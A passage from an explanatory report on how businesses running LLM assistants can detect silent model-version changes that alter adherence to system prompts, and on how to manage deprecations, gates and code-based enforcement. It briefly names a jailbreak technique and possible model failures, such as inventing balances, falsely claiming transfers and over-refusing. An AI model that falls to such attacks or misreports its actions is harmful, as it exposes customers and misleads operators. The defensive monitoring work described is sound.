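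The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Anthropic offered none when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, so an operator using Claude needs a test based on the output text.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recovered much of this sensitivity from text alone. They looked for border inputs, prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Before choosing a token, a model gives each one a score. If an update moves two tied scores apart by $\delta$, the probability of the higher-scoring token becomes

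$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. For $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is 0.51 at a temperature of 1 but 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01. At low temperature, a tiny change in the model can therefore turn an even split between two answers into the same answer nearly every time.

The researchers searched for border inputs by sending very short random inputs three times each at zero temperature and keeping those that produced different answers. They recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then collected three new answers per input at each later check. If an input has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same answer all three times, but only about a one in a thousand chance of doing so on all five inputs.

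Checking a model every hour with 15 requests would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices and detect changes with an AUC of 0.9. The closest competing method that used only text needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Monitoring 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model.

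The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token of output wasn't visible. The researchers also left out expensive endpoints, so the results provide little evidence about the largest GPT and Claude models.

### A check on current GPT and Claude models

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a letter, number or colour, because each model has its own favourites. They collected 1,000 answers per prompt as a reference and 50 per prompt for each check, and compared the counts with a chi-squared test. They then combined the five p-values:

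$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

This lets one revealing prompt outweigh several uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is 0.005.

With 50 answers per prompt, the check was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models whose costs the researchers analysed. The models it had to tell apart included closely related ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, so it should detect when an alias is switched to a new generation of model. The researchers didn't test small updates to a single model, which may be harder to detect.

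| Method | What the service must return | New requests per check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text | About 250 | Under $1 per audit |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | Token probabilities | 10 in the main experiments | $0.14 a year at one request an hour |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | Text, at very low temperature | 15 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
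| Miao and colleagues | Text | 250 | $0.035 per check for GPT-6 Sol, $0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

### Changes that leave priority alone

A monitor can detect that a model's outputs have changed, but not why. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and accumulates evidence over successive checks. When it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Nothing suggests that the model's weights or the priority it gave to system prompts had changed.

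Changes in settings can also set off the alarm. When Miao and colleagues kept the model constant and changed only its system prompt or output settings, large changes, such as adding a persona or a long irrelevant text, set off the alarm every time for GPT-6 Sol. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test designed to ignore such changes still flagged a change of reasoning effort 61% of the time, compared with 78% for a different model. The bank might still want to know about a change of reasoning effort, since it can affect the priority given to system prompts.

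The size of a shift is also a weak guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a programming test.

### Losses of priority that raise no alarm

A general test, such as asking the model to pick a colour, could miss a change that only affects how the model handles conflicts between user and operator instructions, because the test contains no such conflict. Monitoring real conversations would hardly help. If 2% of requests from a bank's customers break one of its rules, and the model's adherence on those requests falls by four percentage points, only 0.08% of all replies change. Dima and colleagues couldn't detect a change in 1% of texts, even with 22,000 texts per batch.

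Behaviour can also change in one respect and stay constant in another. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that behaviour drifted under an unchanged Claude model name from the 4.6 generation. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one didn't change, so a single overall score could have missed the drift.

The bank can reduce this blind spot by including its full system prompt and some conflict prompts in the regular check. Gao and colleagues' test works with any prompts, but it would also detect a change if the assistant merely declined football questions in new words. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a more direct test that first scores each reply for a chosen behaviour, which for the bank could be whether the reply obeyed the system prompt.

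The test then places a series of bets that the two versions' scores differ by more than a set tolerance. It starts with a stake of 1 and raises an alarm if it grows to $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. The bank can check the result after every prompt without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The original procedure sends each prompt to both versions, so after a silent update the bank would have to use saved replies from the old version. For the rule against moving money, the bank could instead compare which tools the model chooses, as *AgentProv* (2026) does.

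### From an alarm to the conflict prompts

Suppose the bank runs Miao and colleagues' check on GPT-6 Sol every day, for about $13 a year. With a 5% threshold, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the model doesn't change. If it repeats the check after each alarm and acts only when both results are significant, the expected number falls to about one. This assumes that false alarms in the two checks are independent, which is optimistic because both checks use the same saved reference.

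After a confirmed alarm, the bank reruns its frozen suite of conflict prompts and controls and compares the results for each prompt with those it saved before the change. It can also look for a changelog entry near the date of the alarm. If adherence has fallen, the comparison shows which rules were affected. If it hasn't, the bank can record new reference answers for the daily check so that the same change doesn't trigger more alarms.

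The bank should still keep the old results of the conflict suite. Each update might lower adherence by two points, too little to be significant with 400 prompts. If the bank replaced its baseline after every update, it could lose eight points over four updates without detecting a significant fall. Because the daily check may miss a loss of priority, the bank should also run the full suite at regular intervals, whatever that check shows.

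## What version changes mean for operators

Once its tests reveal a shift, the bank has to decide how much it matters, and that depends on the rule. Suppose adherence to every rule drops by two percentage points. If 500 customers a month ask about football or other forbidden topics, ten more of them get an answer, which is embarrassing at worst. If 50 people a month try to skip the identity check, the assistant reveals one more account balance a month, possibly to a thief. If 20 a month ask it to move money, it makes one more forbidden transfer every two or three months. With $n_r$ conflicts a month over rule $r$, and a cost of $c_r$ for each breach, the expected extra cost is

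$$\sum_r n_r\,[A_r(\text{old}) - A_r(\text{new})]\,c_r$$

Suppose an update raises adherence by five points on football questions and lowers it by one point on the identity check. It prevents 25 breaches a month and causes one every two months. The average adherence rate goes up, but the bank is worse off if revealing a balance does more than 50 times as much harm as naming the winner of a match.

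Stronger priority can also cause problems, mostly because operators write prompts by trial and error against a model that ignores part of what they write. Besides the emphatic orders that Claude Opus 4.5 could over-apply, a prompt may contain rules that the operator never meant literally, such as the bank's limit of 80 words. An older version might have exceeded the limit when a customer asked for a complete list of mortgage fees, and nobody at the bank would have minded. A newer version that cuts the list short ranks the instructions correctly, but the customer doesn't get all the fees they asked for.

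Ted Sanders of OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was impossible to keep a new model from doing worse on some prompts, especially those tuned to an older model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Notice periods and retirement

How long an operator has to adapt depends on the developer. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google tells operators that stable Gemini models "usually don't change" and promises two weeks' notice by email before it moves an alias that ends in "latest". These were the terms in the second half of 2026:

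| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to pin | dated snapshot | dated name, or dateless from the 4.6 generation | stable name |
| Notice of retirement | at least 6 months; at least 3 for specialised variants; previews may get only 2 weeks | at least 60 days | at least 2 weeks for previews |
| Requests after retirement | fail | fail | may go to a newer model |

Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it from its own platforms on 30 November, along with the dateless alias claude-sonnet-4-5. Requests to either name now return an error. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, but McCauley and colleagues' benchmark only covers models up to Sonnet 4.6, so operators who switched couldn't use it to check how the change would affect their rules. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google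 manages have their own retirement dates, so some operators may have longer to switch.

Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. In 2025 the notice ranged from 62 to 189 days, while every retirement announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also gives each active model an earliest possible retirement date. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 15 October 2026, so Anthropic could announce Haiku's retirement at any time.

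OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for the oldest GPT-4o snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records the announcement on 22 April 2026 and a shutdown date of 23 October. The two later GPT-4o snapshots got only three months. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would retire them and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

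The recommended replacement can also change while an operator is preparing to move. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for the GPT-5 snapshot that it retires on 11 December. By November, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. An operator that had tested its prompt on GPT-5.6 Sol could still move to that model, but it was already a generation behind.

On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated two stable models in its Gemini API, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and began sending requests for them to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash was eight weeks old, and Google's changelog has no earlier entry about either retirement.

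In September, Google wrote that it would serve its Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, dates the deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 November. Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A bank that had pinned Gemini 2.5 Pro and missed the announcement would still be requesting that model by name, but would be running one from a different product line that it had never tested.

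Google Cloud, by contrast, typically returns an error for a retired model name. An error takes the bank's assistant offline, but somebody notices within minutes. A redirect keeps the assistant running, so the bank could go weeks without noticing that the new version gives its system prompt less priority.

### What pinning can and can't do

Pinning protects an operator from an alias that moves to another snapshot, and it keeps the old version available for comparison. But developers can still change the serving systems and hidden prompts around a pinned model, or withdraw settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Under earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models already rejected any value other than the default. Operators therefore can't lower the temperature on those models to get more consistent answers, or use the border-input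 method of detecting silent changes, which needs a very low temperature.

Developers can withdraw their testing and storage tools as well. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and its Evals platform, where operators could keep and run tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026. A bank that kept its system prompt and its only record of old test results on these services would have to move both. It is safer to store the prompt, the frozen test suite and the saved replies on the bank's own systems from the start.

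A pinned model also gets no better at resisting attacks while attackers learn new ones. For example, OpenAI's Fake Chain-of-Thought attack nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 but rarely worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI will serve the GPT-5.1 snapshot until 1 April 2027, and a bank that keeps using it until then will remain exposed to such attacks.

Operators can pin a version only until the provider retires it. The first GPT-4o snapshot was due to last about 29 months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14, and Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted less than two months. An operator that waits until the last moment to switch also faces a larger change. A bank that moved from the first GPT-4o snapshot straight to GPT-5.6 Sol, the substitute OpenAI suggested, would face several generations of changes at once, including the introduction of reasoning. If the adherence rate then fell, the bank would struggle to work out why.

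Waiting can still help. An operator that skipped GPT-5.2, for example, would have avoided its weakness on disclosure rules. The bank could instead test each new version when it comes out and adopt only those that pass, which would give it much of the same benefit without the risk of a forced move.

### Why developers retire old versions

Serving an old model takes computing capacity that a developer could use for a new one. Anthropic gives this as its reason for retiring models, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping them public. To preserve capacity, Google limited its 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, before it deprecated any of them. OpenAI adds that a shorter list of models makes it easier for operators to choose the right one, and that usage of some of its retired models was declining.

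The other argument for retiring older models is safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the replacements as safer and more capable, and the figures for prompt injection mostly support this. If thousands of businesses stayed on models vulnerable to a known attack, their customers would bear the risk. But a developer can't train a model to be more secure and guarantee that its other behaviour stays the same, so an operator that wants the security improvement has to accept the other changes too.

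These arguments justify retiring models better than they justify retiring them at short notice. Sanders said about o3-mini that OpenAI didn't want to force operators to swap models every few months, and OpenAI then kept it for another year and a half before its planned shutdown in October 2026. Serving a low-traffic model for a few more months presumably costs little, though none of the three developers publishes the figures needed to confirm this.

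Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, users who value that model have to migrate and researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. It will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat McCauley and colleagues' comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past models available again, but it hasn't given a date.

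### Contracts and gates

Since the bank can't stop a developer from releasing or retiring versions, it needs a procedure for deciding when to accept one. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, proposed one in April. It starts with a production contract, which despite its name is an internal document: the operator writes down what the model must do, with measurable thresholds. The operator then groups its tests by the risk they address, runs each several times and scores every group separately. Finally, a compatibility gate blocks the new version and starts a review if any group misses its threshold. In symbols, the operator adopts the version only if

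$$A_k(\text{new}) \geq \tau_k \quad \text{for every risk category } k$$

where $\tau_k$ is the threshold for category $k$. Their example is an assistant that writes code. It must pass more than 95% of the tests of database code, produce correctly formatted data every time, and commit no security violations. The bank might set 90% for football questions, allow no failures on the identity check, and add a limit on wrongful refusals of its control prompts. A good score on football questions then couldn't compensate for a revealed balance.

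Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure on seven Claude models, from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication code, data validation and structured output, entered them by hand in Claude's web interface, and ran each three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed stable across models, but formatting varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Scoring by category drew attention to the formatting problems.

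The trial is weak evidence that gates work. It had no operator system prompt for a user to contradict, so it did not measure priority. Anthropic's system prompt for the web interface also changes between versions, so the researchers may have compared prompts as well as models. They didn't publish pass rates for each category, and no real update depended on the result. Some comparisons were between small and large models instead of successive versions.

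A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. Chishti and colleagues took this as a sign of an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but ordinary randomness could also explain it, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

They chose their thresholds by intuition and leave open how to set them. Suppose the bank requires 95% on 100 independent prompts in a category. A version whose true rate is 96% would fail about 21% of the time, and one whose true rate is 92% would pass about 18% of the time. With four such categories, the better version would fail at least one, and be blocked, 61% of the time. The bank could reduce these errors by using more prompts, or by repeating a failed category with new prompts before rejecting the version.

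Zero tolerance is also less strict than it sounds. If a version passes all $n$ prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 20 prompts on the identity check this is 14%, and the bank would need about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

A gate also works only if the operator can refuse the update. The bank can refuse a new named version until the developer retires the old one. When Google redirects a model name to another version or a developer changes a hidden prompt, customers are already using the changed service by the time the bank tests it. The gate can then only trigger a response. The options Chishti and colleagues list are adapting the prompt, changing the workflow and switching to a fallback.

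### Rewording, staged rollout and enforcement in code

Rewording the prompt is the quickest response. It needs no new software, and firmer wording added about 15 points on average in McCauley and colleagues' tests. But the bank has to do it again for each version, because wording that one model needs can make another refuse too much. While two versions are in service, it also has to maintain two prompts and match each to its model. If it rewrites the prompt until the new version passes the frozen suite, it should confirm the result on conflict prompts that it didn't use while rewriting, because the new wording may work only on the suite's tests.

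If a model follows a rule less closely as a conversation gets longer, the operator may be able to repeat the rule. On 3 December 2026, Google added a preview feature that lets operators send new system instructions partway through a conversation with Gemini 4 models, which Anthropic already allowed with Claude. The bank could restate its rules after every twenty messages. It would have to test this on each version too, since some reminders of this kind made OpenAI's retrained GPT-5-Mini less robust.

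It is becoming harder to train a private version of the model on the bank's rules. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new training. It retires fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the models they are based on.

In a staged rollout, the operator sends a small share of its customers to the new version first and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad version and tests it on real requests, but small losses of priority take a long time to detect. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 requests a day, 2% of them conflict with a rule, and 5% go to the new version. The new version receives ten of these conflicts a day. If adherence has fallen from a well-established 92% to 88%, the bank needs about 400 conflicts for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which takes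 40 days, or two thirds of Anthropic's minimum notice. A person or a judge model also has to find the conflicts among the other requests. A frozen suite can supply 400 conflicts in an afternoon. The rollout is better at catching problems the suite left out, such as a sudden rise in refusals that makes customers complain.

The operator also needs to be able to roll back to the old version. This works only while that version is available, so the bank should finish its rollout well before the retirement date. On the Gemini API, a rollback can fail without an error. An operator that switched back to gemini-3.7-flash after 8 October would have received Gemini 3.8 Flash again. After retirement, the only fallback is another model, which the bank also has to test in advance.

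Neither of these remedies guarantees that the model will obey. Code outside the model can do so for some rules, because it doesn't depend on how a version ranks instructions. The bank's four rules differ in how far this is possible:

| Rule | What code can do | What still depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give no balance before an identity check | Withhold the balance from the model until the check succeeds | Whether the assistant invents a balance |
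| Never move money | Give the model no tool for making transfers | Whether it falsely claims to have made one |
| Recommend no other bank | Search replies for other banks' names and block them | Telling a recommendation from a harmless mention |
| Discuss only banking | Send each message to a separate classifier first | Nearly all of the judgement |

The first two rules do the most harm when broken and are the easiest to enforce in this way. If the model never receives the balance, it can't reveal it, even after an update that halves its adherence rate. The prompt should still contain both rules so that the assistant explains the check to customers instead of guessing, but the bank no longer relies on them for security.

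Code helps less with the other two rules. A filter for names would block a correct answer to a customer who asks how to send money to an account at another bank. A topic classifier is usually a language model or something similar, so it can make mistakes and needs its own pinned version and tests. The classifier can still reduce the effect of an update. If it stops 90% of breaches whatever the model version, a fall in adherence from 95% to 88% raises the share of conflicts that end in a breach from 0.5% to 1.2%, instead of from 5% to 12%.

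Chishti and colleagues didn't compare the remedies experimentally, so the case for code is based on how such systems work. Someone also has to write and maintain the checks, which can contain bugs of their own. It makes sense for the bank to use code checks for balances and transfers, and to rely on the prompt and the test suite for football questions.

### Whether developers must announce changes in behaviour

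The notice periods cover the retirement of a model, while Google's promise about "latest" names covers a change of version. None of these policies commits a company to warning operators that a model will give their instructions more or less weight. OpenAI has told programmers to expect such changes. In 2025 its API reference, which Apidog reproduces, classed differences in how snapshots respond to prompts as backwards-compatible, meaning that they don't break existing software. In OpenAI's example, the same system message could work differently on two snapshots of GPT-4o. OpenAI advised operators to pin a version and run their own tests.

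Google Cloud's deprecation policy for Gemini products, such as its coding assistant, appears under "Discontinuation of Services" in its terms of service and applies only to listed features. An operator that needs warning of a change in behaviour could ask for a separate clause. The clause would be easier to enforce if it named events that the developer controls, such as a new default reasoning effort, an edited hidden prompt or a redirected model name. The two sides could disagree about a vaguer term such as "significant changes in behaviour".

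Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to operators that build the models into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those operators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The Act's list of minimum contents includes the model's intended tasks, release date, and input and output formats, but not how the model ranks instructions or how that ranking has changed since the last version. The article also sets no notice period for changes in behaviour. If a developer had documented how reliably its model follows operators' instructions, an update that altered this would arguably oblige the developer to revise the documentation, but perhaps only after customers had encountered the new behaviour.

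Regulators have also begun to take an interest in system prompts. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 research papers and compared their claims with recent policies, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They found that policymakers often assume a system prompt gives stable control over a model's behaviour, but that the technical evidence doesn't consistently support this, and they warn of a "false sense of control".

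A prompt that an inspector approved under one version of a model can have a different effect under the next, even if its wording stays the same. If a bank has to show a regulator that its assistant protects customers' balances, it will need both the prompt and the test results for each version that used it.
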